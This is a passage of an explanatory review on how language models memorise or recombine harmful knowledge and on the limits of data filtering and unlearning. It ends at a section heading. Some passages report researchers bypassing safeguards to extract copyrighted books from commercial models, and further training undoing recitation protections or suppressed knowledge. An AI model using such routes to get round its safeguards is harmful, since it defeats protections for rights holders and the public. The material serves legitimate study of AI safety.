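# Memorised and Recombined Harmful Outputs, and What the Difference Means for Unlearning

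## What memorised and recombined outputs are, and how models are made to forget

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given. It can produce dangerous outputs in two ways. A memorised output reproduces text or a fact that the model stored from its training data. A recombined output is one that the model assembles from other information it learned or a user gave it. The output itself was not in the training data, and each piece of information may be harmless alone.

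Besides training a model to refuse dangerous requests, developers can target the knowledge itself in two ways. Data filtering removes chosen material from the training data before training starts. Unlearning changes a finished model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Both methods act on stored material rather than directly on the model's ability to work something out.

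### How knowledge sits in a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It writes a passage by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if each of ten tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model produces all ten about 35% of the time.

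Training sets these probabilities. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out more or less random. The training program feeds in a passage, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly so that the real token becomes more likely. It then repeats this with the next passage. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which are small by current standards, each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, or roughly 80 tokens per parameter.

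Training on one passage changes many parameters slightly, and each parameter is shaped by many passages, so no single parameter holds a fact the way a database row does. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer can search the training data for a document and delete it, but after training there is no clean way to find and remove that document's contribution to the parameters.

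*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates training, which reduces errors on a finite set of examples, from learning, which reduces errors on the wider range of text that the examples came from. Developers want learning, because a model that handled only its own training passages would be of little use. The ability to handle new text also lets a model produce text that was not in its training data.

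### Three meanings of memorisation

Researchers use the word "memorised" in at least three ways, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

The strictest definition of memorisation is extraction, meaning that the model reproduces training text word for word. The usual test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest exactly. This test can mislead because some text is easy to guess. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, describe a sentence about a murder that a model completes with "John Doe", a stock name that would be likely whether or not the sentence was in the training data. They checked whether a continuation stays likely after many unrelated openings. For the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier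 methods would label memorised were common in this sense.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) instead compares training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. It uses OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and Wikipedia entries from before and after the model's training cutoff. The model completed the last ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages, but also for about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of the apparent ten-token extractions were false positives. This result is not directly comparable with that of Tiwari and colleagues, who test whether a continuation belongs to one particular opening. A phrase that the model stored because it is common would fail their test. But both results show that an exact match, especially a short one, is weak evidence on its own that the model stored the text.

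The opposite error is also possible, because a model may have stored something of a text it never outputs. For Llama 3.1 70B and passages from books, Cooper and colleagues found that a 50-token continuation with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could still be more likely than predictability alone would explain. In practice, nobody would ever see such a passage by sampling from the model.

In factual memorisation, the model can give the content of a document in any wording. A model trained on an encyclopedia article about cats' eyes can explain why cats see well in the dark without repeating a sentence of the article. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with documents about invented events, because models could hardly have learned the answers anywhere else. It reports that models often learn facts without memorising the documents word for word, and that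 the conditions that favour one kind of memorisation may not favour the other. The models gained least from structured lists of the invented facts and more from varied documents such as news stories and blog posts, though some of the results leave open whether they learned each fact or only the general patterns of the fictional material. For dangerous knowledge, factual memorisation matters most, because a person who wants to do harm doesn't need a source's exact words.

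Counterfactual memorisation asks a causal question: how much does the model's performance on an item depend on that item having been in the training data? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training document x as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x ∈ S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x ∉ S]

Here S is a random part of the training data, A(S) is the model trained on S, M is the share of tokens in x that this model predicts correctly, and E is an average over many such models. The score is the average accuracy on x of models trained with x, minus that of models trained without it.

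In a made-up case with eight models, four were trained on data that included an odd sentence. They predict 90%, 80%, 90% and 80% of its tokens, an average of 85%. The other four were trained without the sentence and predict 30%, 20%, 40% and 30%, an average of 30%. The score is 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55, so the sentence is strongly memorised. If a thousand websites carry the same legal notice, models trained with one particular copy might predict 95% of its tokens, and models trained without that copy might predict 94%, because the other copies are still in their training data. The score is then 0.01.

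Real data behave similarly. For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Texts in unusual formats, such as a report all in capitals, scored as high as 0.65, while near-identical stock-market notices scored about 0.04.

That low score can mislead, because a dangerous fact that appears in a thousand documents would score near zero for each of them, even though the model learned it entirely from its training data. A proper test of whether a model stored such a fact requires training new models without any of the documents that state it, which is why most counterfactual studies use small models. Tiwari and colleagues needed 50 separate retraining runs to score 50 short sequences, with a model of only 124 million parameters.

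### Where recombination happens

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives a harmless example of recombination with the question "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born?" Answering it takes two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the prize that year. Many documents state one of these facts, but probably very few, if any, put them together.

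The model can combine the facts in written reasoning, called chain of thought. It writes that Swift was born in 1989, then that Cela won in 1989, then the answer. A person or a monitoring program can read the intermediate step.

A model can also join two separately learned facts without writing down the link, which researchers call latent two-hop reasoning. When told to answer at once, for example, a model may give Cela's name with nothing before it. Evans presumes that the model combined the two facts in its forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into the next token.

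The work can also happen during training. Suppose many documents each contain a small hint of an underlying pattern, but none states it. In fitting them all, the model may come to represent the pattern, and may later be able to describe it with none of the documents in the prompt. Evans counts both this and the silent case as out-of-context reasoning, because the steps don't appear in the model's context in either case.

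Some or all of the pieces may also come from outside the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when the prompt supplied it, an effect called in-context reintroduction.

A recombined answer and a memorised one can look identical. Evans concedes that it is often impossible to be sure which one a given answer is, and picks examples that are very unlikely to have been in the training data. That is reasonable for Taylor Swift and the Nobel Prize, but it is much harder to judge what the data contained for a technical question when nobody outside the developer can search it.

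### The ground in between

Memorised and recombined outputs are the two ends of a scale. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete word for word. They then deleted those exact sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them.

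Most of these completions came from near-copies and shorter fragments that had stayed in the data, not from recombination. When the filter also deleted passages that only partly overlapped with the targets, the share fell to about 1%. Some of the other completions were easy patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen the sequence. Leakage is material that was supposed to be removed but stayed in the data, often as a paraphrase or a passing mention. Researchers have to rule it out before they can claim that a model worked something out.

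*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) shows that many imperfect copies of a text can leave a stronger trace in a model than one exact copy. The researchers planted artificial sequences in training data, then measured how reliably a test could detect that the model had trained on them, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ten exact copies scored 0.90, and ten versions with four tokens changed in each scored 0.87. With about a third of the tokens changed, the score was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy. A filter that looks for exact repeats will therefore miss much of the text that contributes to memorisation.

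Paraphrases lie a little further along the scale, followed by answers that join two facts, and then by conclusions that take many steps to reach from material with no obvious connection to the target. For an answer in the middle, asking how much of it was already in the data makes more sense than asking whether it was "really" memorised.

### Filtering, unlearning and the retrained model

To filter biology text out of training data, O'Brien and colleagues built a filter that first checks each document against a list of keywords. About 92% of documents contained too few keywords to need further checking. A small classifier then scores the rest and drops those above a threshold. Their strictest version skips the classifier and drops every document the keywords flag, which came to 8.4% of the main training set. Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't remove anything from a model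 that already exists.

Unlearning is applied to models that have already been trained. The developer picks a forget set, which is the material the model should lose, and a retain set, which is the material it should keep. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which takes away the influence of training data on the model, from suppression, which only makes certain outputs less likely. An output filter that blocks a topic is purely suppression, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

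The usual standard for removal is a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, since data left out of training cannot have influenced its parameters. Retraining a large model for every deletion costs far too much, so unlearning methods try to approximate the retrained model by adjusting the existing one.

Under this standard, a perfectly unlearned model should still answer questions about the forget set correctly if a retrained model could do so by generalising from the remaining data. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of removing two circles and a star from a dataset that has many other circles but few other stars. The retrained model still recognises the two circles but not the star. They propose the word "untraining" for undoing the effect of particular examples, and would keep "unlearning" for removing the whole concept those examples represent, as if the model had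 never trained on any instance of it. Privacy requests require untraining, while removing dangerous knowledge requires unlearning in this narrower sense. Developers can rarely list every document relevant to such knowledge.

Even a complete list would not determine what the model can output. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. Some researchers therefore set a stricter goal, deep unlearning, which also requires that the target cannot be deduced from the facts the model retains.

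### Measuring dangerous knowledge with safe questions

Publishing questions about dangerous knowledge could itself do harm, so researchers test models with hazard proxies, which cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind but safe to release. The best known is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Experts wrote them to cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed anything they judged sensitive.

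Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had held back as too sensitive to publish. The models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so WMDP seems to be a fair stand-in for more hazardous questions of the same type.

WMDP also serves as a test for unlearning methods. Li and colleagues introduced it with RMU, a method that disturbs a model's internal activity on hazardous text while holding it steady on ordinary text. RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, and lowered its score on a broad test of general knowledge by only one point. But after an earlier version of the method had lowered a model's cybersecurity score, further training on cybersecurity text brought the score back, which suggests that version suppressed the knowledge rather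 than removing it.

WMDP is best at measuring whether a model has the separate pieces of knowledge an attack would need. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps of an attack. They also warn that simple recall may account for much of a model's biology score, since many of the biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the training data.

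The benchmark's design addresses recombination by targeting the components of a harmful output for removal, as well as the output itself. This approach is limited because many components are ordinary science. Li and colleagues chose mainly offensive knowledge for the questions and want models to keep general biology and computer science. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues raise a similar concern about filtered training data. Even after the explicit statement of a fact is removed, a model might still infer it from hints scattered through other documents.

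## The argument that removing data does not remove what can be inferred from the rest

A model may still be able to produce information that its developer has completely deleted, if the model's remaining knowledge implies it. Since 2024, several research groups have argued that this limits what filtering and unlearning can do for safety. They argue mostly from theory about what a model could infer, and don't establish how often real models do so.

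### Tigers and zebras

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, sort a model's knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest pieces, and theorems, which are concepts that the model can define from them. The six axioms in their example are ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is also big and striped is a tiger. Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

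Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from reasoning about tigers and removes the concept "tiger" perfectly. The model still has the concepts "cat", "big" and "striped", and it needs the last two to recognise zebras. If a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove a concept such as "striped", which would make the model worse at recognising zebras.

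Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. Their definition covers knowledge that was never in the model as well as knowledge that was removed, so it applies to filtered models too. A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because the best result any method could achieve is a model trained without data about tigers. That model would still contain the concepts of cats, size and stripes, so the user's one-sentence definition would work on it just as well.

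They put the claim in symbols. M is the original model, X̂ is the forbidden material, and M̂ is the model after perfect unlearning of X̂. Then

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

With a suitable prompt, the unlearned model gives about the same outputs on the forbidden material as the original model gives without one. For example, the original model answers yes when asked whether tigers have tails, and the unlearned model does too if the prompt first defines a tiger as a big, striped cat, because cats have tails.

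The approximation is limited because a prompt restores only what follows from the prompt and the model's remaining knowledge together. The definition in the example is not enough for the model to work out where wild tigers live, since nothing about cats, size or stripes implies the answer. The user would have to supply such facts, and so would need to know them already or find them. Shumailov and colleagues argue for the approximation but ran no experiment to measure how close it is.

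Later experiments suggest that the argument describes ideal unlearning better than it describes many existing methods. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on facts about invented authors, then applied six unlearning methods to remove some of those facts. They then asked the models about the removed facts, with the relevant passage in the prompt. For one model, Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by between 15.5% and 100% from its level before unlearning. Three of the methods, including RMU, brought it nearly to zero. In one example, the model repeated a meaningless syllable after RMU, even though the prompt contained the answer.

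This damage is an avoidable side effect. A developer removing dangerous knowledge might welcome it, but Peng and colleagues study benign material, such as a user's own records, where it is a fault. They added a term to the training objective of three of the methods to reward the model for using supplied passages correctly. Average scores, out of a maximum of 1, rose from 0.54 to 0.98 on Gemma-2B-IT and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen3-8B. The models still failed to recall the removed facts unaided about as often as before. So a model can forget a fact and still use it when it is supplied, as the theory assumes.

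Shumailov and colleagues conclude that unlearning can't enforce a content policy by itself, and that developers also need to check queries and answers while the model is in use. They expect those checks to have limits too, partly because whether a query is harmful can depend on its context. They also consider teaching the model that certain knowledge is off limits. But the developer would have to foresee each harmful use, and a user can infer from a refusal that they are on the right track.

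### Information that no document states

In the tiger case, a user supplies the missing definition. The model may also be able to derive the missing item from its training data, even if no document states it. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appears directly in the training data, from latent information, which the model can derive from patterns across that data. In their example, the training data includes one sentence about Carlos going to a birthday party at Susan's house on Thursday and another about Susan living in Philadelphia. A model trained on both may infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, though this could be wrong because he might join the party by video.

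Unlike observed information, latent information has no document of its own that a developer could delete before training. It ranges from one-step deductions like this one to concepts such as "Spiderman" and skills such as mathematical reasoning. Bogen and colleagues don't try to define exactly where a deduction becomes a concept.

They argue that removing data and controlling outputs are therefore different jobs, and that doing one doesn't guarantee the other. They describe a developer who retrains a model without one person's records but keeps the records of many similar people. A user gives the model that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers a health condition from what it learned about the others. Even a false inference of this kind could violate the person's privacy.

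Controlling a model's outputs would still not control what people do with them. A user who already has most of a dangerous procedure may lack only one detail, which looks harmless by itself. Bogen and colleagues point out that preventing this would require anticipating how people will use outputs in any number of situations, which no unlearning method can do.

It is also hard to decide how much to delete. If a developer removes only the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, photographs of people in Halloween costumes stay in the data. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, red, blue and the human form might stop the model from drawing Spiderman, but it would also remove much else. Facts raise the same difficulty. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model made to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital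 of France. The training data can't settle this, so somebody has to set a policy.

Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse them. The training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a picture that looks like him.

The Mickey Mouse case is weaker evidence of inference than it first appears, because CommonCanvas's training data include people's own photographs of the character, for instance from Disney World. If the aim was to keep him out of the model, this is a case of leakage. A clean test of inference would need training data with no pictures of him. The case better supports another of their points, that developers select data by a rule, such as the type of licence, which may not match the concept they want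 to remove from the model.

### Three ways to stop an inference

Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants a model to unlearn C. If the model retains A and B and can still reason, it can derive C again, for example in its chain of thought. To prevent this, the developer can remove A or B, remove the model's ability to draw inferences, or block only the inference from A and B to C.

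Suppose a model is meant to unlearn that Camilo José Cela won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The model could still infer this from Swift's birth year and the year of Cela's prize. Preventing that inference means removing one of these two facts, which are both harmless and which people ask about for their own sake. Even that may not be enough, because Swift named the album *1989* after her birth year, and a model that lost the date but kept the story behind the title could recover it.

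Removing the premises does more harm when they are useful science. Bogen and colleagues note that ordinary school chemistry is enough to derive some dangerous results, and that removing all of it would be going too far. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that removal can also affect safety, because a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to notice and avoid similar flaws in new situations.

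Barez and colleagues add that a harmful capability may not depend on a few premises that a developer could find and remove. In their account, knowledge is fairly localised, like a particular fact, while capabilities come from many pieces of knowledge interacting, possibly across different fields. A harmful capability can therefore emerge from pieces that are all benign. Single documents are easy to identify, and a fact spread over many documents is harder to trace but still traceable. A problem-solving skill built on general language and reasoning has no obvious set of source documents. This argument is based on how capabilities are built, so it doesn't show how often a particular dangerous capability would survive a particular deletion.

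Taking away a model's ability to infer would stop it from working out the removed information from what remains, but it would also make the model useless. Bogen and colleagues compare language models with personal computers, which can run so many useful programs that nobody can reliably stop them from running harmful ones. A device with a single function, such as a toaster, is safer in this respect but much less useful.

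*Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) tests how concept unlearning affects image generators' ability to combine things in a picture. The more completely a method erased its target, the more it tended to damage the model's ability to draw several objects together and place them correctly. Two of the methods that erased most completely scored 73.11 and 49.49 on a measure of image quality where lower is better and the original model scores about 17.8. These results are only suggestive for language models, because arranging objects in a picture is very different from deducing a fact.

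The selective block would be ideal if it worked, but the model would have to treat A and B as ordinary facts except when they are combined to derive C. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and this exception makes the rule more complex. Training may instead produce a shallow block that a reworded question or a little more training can bypass, or a broad one that damages other reasoning. This is the least secure step in the argument, because a general tendency doesn't rule out a method that teaches the exception. Refusal training already does something similar, but it only suppresses outputs, so the model can still derive C even though it usually won't state it.

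The dilemma also disappears when little else depends on A, B and C, since the developer can then remove all three.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining, which removes a list of examples, from unlearning, which removes a whole concept. Unlearning in this sense might address the problem of what a model can infer from the remaining data, though how far it helps depends on how they define the two terms.

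Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A the training procedure. Untraining aims for A(D∖S), the retrained model. Training involves chance, so the formal definition compares the probabilities of different results. Write U for the model that the untraining method produces. For every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U ∈ R] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the method gives exactly the same spread of results as retraining. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no result can be more than about 11% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

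A method can meet this definition without removing the target. If S contains only the documents that state C, a retrained model that infers C from A and B will still output C, so under this definition the unlearned model should too. Triantafillou and colleagues make the general point that if the examples in S have little influence on the model's answers, whether about those examples or anything else, the right way to unlearn them is to leave the model unchanged.

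Unlearning aims for A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every training example of the concept, such as all the documents about tigers. This is a harder target than that of untraining, because the forget set S may contain only a sample of those examples. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted data in which methods built for untraining failed catastrophically when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

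But Shumailov and colleagues begin with a model that never trained on tigers and has still learned about cats, size and stripes. Unlearning in this stronger sense removes what the model learned from tiger documents outside S, but the model can still infer things about tigers from the rest. A developer could expand S_full to include everything that helps a model reason about tigers, but it would then have to include zebras too. For very general abilities, there may be no sensible S_full. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude such abilities from their definition, giving the example of edge detection, which an image model can learn from many kinds of pictures.

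Yoon and colleagues would go further and reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data. They imagine a model trained on worked mathematical solutions that its developer had no right to use. If the model had learned from those solutions how to solve other problems, making it fail the original questions would be weak evidence that their influence was gone. Under the retraining standard, the model may keep that skill only if a model trained without the solutions would also have it. They therefore classify WMDP as a test of whether a method suppresses a capability. A low score is useful, but it can't show that the model matches one that never saw the material.

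### How much the argument proves

The argument shows that a model can rebuild removed knowledge. How likely or easy this is depends on whether the information needed to infer it survived the deletion and how well the model reasons from that information. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) supports the premise that removal can leave other routes open, reporting that facts removed by current methods can leak through alternative lines of reasoning.

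In the tiger example, the premises are sure to survive filtering, and the derivation takes one step. A harder case might need five separate facts with no substitutes. If an imperfect filter independently removes each fact with probability one half, all five survive only one time in 32. If the model then has to take twelve steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the chain without a mistake about 54% of the time. The overall success rate is therefore under 2%, and a novice may be unable to tell a correct result from a faulty one.

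These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower. Many conclusions can be reached in several ways, which makes them much harder to block, and a model that checks its work will do better than the simple multiplication suggests. Still, the arithmetic shows how a filter that misses half the relevant facts could prevent most reconstructions of a conclusion that needs all of them. Doubts about a model's reasoning also weaken as models improve, but doubts about whether it has the necessary premises should last longer, because better reasoning can't replace a fact that the model has no way of inferring.

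Removing data works most clearly for isolated facts, such as a phone number that nothing else in the data implies. Bogen and colleagues correctly point out that a model might still output the number after the developer has removed every mention of it, because the model has learned the format of phone numbers. But a model that has learned only the area code of a ten-digit number would have to guess the other seven digits from up to ten million possibilities, and the user would have no way of recognising the right one.

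Barez and colleagues call privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it deals with specific, identifiable pieces of data. But some personal information, such as a health condition inferred from other data, is not a specific piece of data.

Experiments on ordinary facts partly fit this pattern. In *GONE* (2026), commonsense relations were much harder to remove from a Llama model than specific facts drawn from Wikidata, a public database. One method removed the relations completely by one measure, but it largely broke the model's ability to answer questions about concepts. The test covered single relations, not chains of reasoning, so it can't show that the model was deriving anything. The commonsense relations may instead be hard to remove because so many documents repeat them.

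Dangerous knowledge probably includes both facts that can be inferred from the remaining data and facts that can't. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that scientific and engineering facts of the sort they filtered are precise and come from a small subset of documents. If so, many of them may be hard to infer, because a result that somebody had to measure in a laboratory often doesn't follow from textbook principles. General methods, and the reasoning that connects them, are more likely to be recoverable after filtering.

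Defenders of filtering also reply that a safeguard can be worth having even if it doesn't make an output impossible. O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as one layer of defence among several. Even someone who wants to reintroduce the missing information in context has to obtain it first. For anyone trying to train the knowledge back into the model, they think getting good data could become the main bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. From this they estimate that suitable training material might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert work. They add that dangerous material could be much harder to assemble than a safe proxy, but acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort spent on such data relates to its effect.

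Bogen and colleagues are far more sceptical of unlearning, but they also do not dismiss it for being imperfect. They advise judges and regulators to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, and suggest that imperfect methods may be enough in some legal settings.

Putting removed knowledge back through the prompt can even be useful when people can reach a model only through its developer's service. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep knowledge with both good and harmful uses in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. This works only if the filtered model can use what the database supplies. The arrangement doesn't work for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't control what goes into the prompt. How much protection filtering gives then depends on how hard the missing material is to find, and it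 adds very little if a web search turns the material up.

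## Tracing model outputs back to their training text

Theory alone can't establish how often real models infer things that aren't stated in their training data. Another approach is to search for the training text behind a trained model's output. Corpus matching searches for training passages with the same wording as the output. Influence functions estimate how much each training document changed the probability of an answer, even if the document is worded differently.

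### Books that models can recite

Long passages from books are the surest examples of memorised output, because a model couldn't reproduce a chapter of a novel word for word by reasoning. Researchers can recognise such passages without seeing the training data by comparing them with a copy of the book.

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) prompted Meta's freely downloadable model Llama 3 70B with the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and reconstructed the whole book almost exactly. They also recovered large parts of several other books, but not of every book they tried. Popular books were easier to extract, probably because the training data contains more copies of them.

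*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), a larger survey of 200 books and 14 downloadable models, found the same unevenness. Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of several books and all of a few, while smaller models generally memorised less. Some models could reproduce particular passages from a book but little else of it. They may never have trained on the whole book, and may have learned the passages from other sources that repeat them. Deleting the book from the training data would not remove those copies.

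Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to bypass safeguards to extract the text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but not from Gemini or Grok. The figures can't be used to rank the models because the settings differed between models.

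Extracting a whole book was also uncommon. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of the text or less.

Safeguards against reciting training text may only suppress it. In a version of Llama 3.1 that still contained the text, Ma and colleagues found that further training undid the protections, and that changes to a tiny fraction of the model's parameters were responsible.

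Exact comparison also misses some memorised text. For one book passage in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the measured probability of an exact continuation was zero, but the probability of a continuation within five small edits of the original was 86%.

### Searching the training data for a match

If researchers don't already know which text an output might come from, they have to search the training data, which they can do only if the developer publishes it or gives them access. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, a tool that searches trillions of training tokens for the source of a model's output.

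OLMoTrace uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. Each step of a search halves the part of the list left to check, so finding a phrase among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The tool finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the data. It then ranks the documents that contain those stretches by how many keywords they share with the output.

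A match between an output and a training document shows that the text was available to the model during training, but not that the model relied on that document. The same phrase may occur in thousands of others, and the model might have written it without having seen this one.

A missing match also doesn't prove that the output is new. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the exact match, so a long passage breaks into short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranks first. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method, on a scale where 100 means that the true source always ranks first.

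A search for a person's name misses sentences that mention them only indirectly, although a model can learn facts from those sentences. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for linking training text to what a model learns, also tracks indirect mentions, such as "he" or "the 47th president" for Donald Trump.

An exact search can overlook many near-copies of a passage. Liu and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and trained a new model, which could still complete many of them. They checked a random selection of those passages and found near-copies of every one in the original data. To catch nearly all such text, their strictest filter deleted any stretch that shared even five tokens in a row with a target, which removed about 31% of all the training tokens.

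Liu and colleagues found no case of what they call creative generalisation, a completion that neither nearby text nor an easy pattern could explain. But their largest model had only 2.8 billion parameters, and they started with passages that a model could already recite, so they were unlikely to find a conclusion that a model had reached by reasoning.

In a second experiment, the researchers took finished models and trained them further (fine-tuning) on a small set of damaged copies of a recent article or post. None of the copies contained a long run of the original's tokens. Many of the models could then complete the original, and larger ones generally did better. A search of the fine-tuning data for long exact matches would have found nothing.

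Liu and colleagues conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from producing a particular text, because even their retrained model completed some of the deleted passages.

### How influence functions work

The direct way to find out how much a document mattered is to train the model again without it, as in studies of counterfactual memorisation. Nobody can do this separately for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model, by calculating how the answer's probability would change if the document had counted slightly more in training. The formula is

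influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L(x, θ) for its error on training document x, and f for the logarithm of the answer's probability, while ∇ gives the direction of steepest increase. Training on the document pushes the parameters in the direction −∇L, which reduces the error. Moving them in the direction ∇f would make the answer more likely. The document therefore makes the answer more likely if the two directions are aligned and less likely if they are opposed.

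The Hessian, H, measures how firmly the training data as a whole holds the parameters in place. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks any push on parameters that the data holds firmly.

In an invented model with two parameters, raising either by one unit raises f by 1. Document A pushes the first parameter up by 0.4, and document B pushes the second up by 0.4. The training data constrains the second parameter four times as strongly as the first, so A scores 0.4 and B scores only 0.1. These scores mean that A made the answer about 1.5 times as likely, and B about 1.1 times as likely.

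A real model has billions of parameters, and H has a row and a column for each, so researchers have to approximate H. Much of the disagreement about influence functions is about how good these approximations are.

### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts with how they work out answers. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical questions, for which it wrote out its working. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

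Scoring all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, even with approximations. Ruis and colleagues therefore scored a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained the answer to a step of the working but ranked below the top 500.

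The documents that ranked highly for mathematics often showed how to do the calculation. The top 100 included a method for finding a slope, in code or mathematical notation, for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different. For the factual questions, the helpful documents mostly differed from one question to the next. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying general procedures learned from many worked examples, rather than looking up answers.

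Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in each answer. For the larger model, however, the top-ranked documents held a slightly bigger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. One might expect the opposite, with facts depending on a few documents and reasoning on many. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a fact may need to appear in many places before a model memorises it. They also say the result could be noise, because the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

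The models might instead look up mathematical answers in rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and the high-ranking documents were plainly relevant. For comparison, they also tested questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly didn't find the same overlap in influential documents.

The study doesn't cover fine-tuning. This omission matters more for current models, because developers now do much of their work on reasoning after pretraining. The study also tested only school mathematics, whereas a long technical answer may depend on both procedures and obscure facts.

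Separate training experiments support the idea that a model can learn procedures from text unrelated to the final task. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on data generated by explicit algorithms and found that particular kinds of data improved particular algorithmic skills.

### How far to trust the estimates

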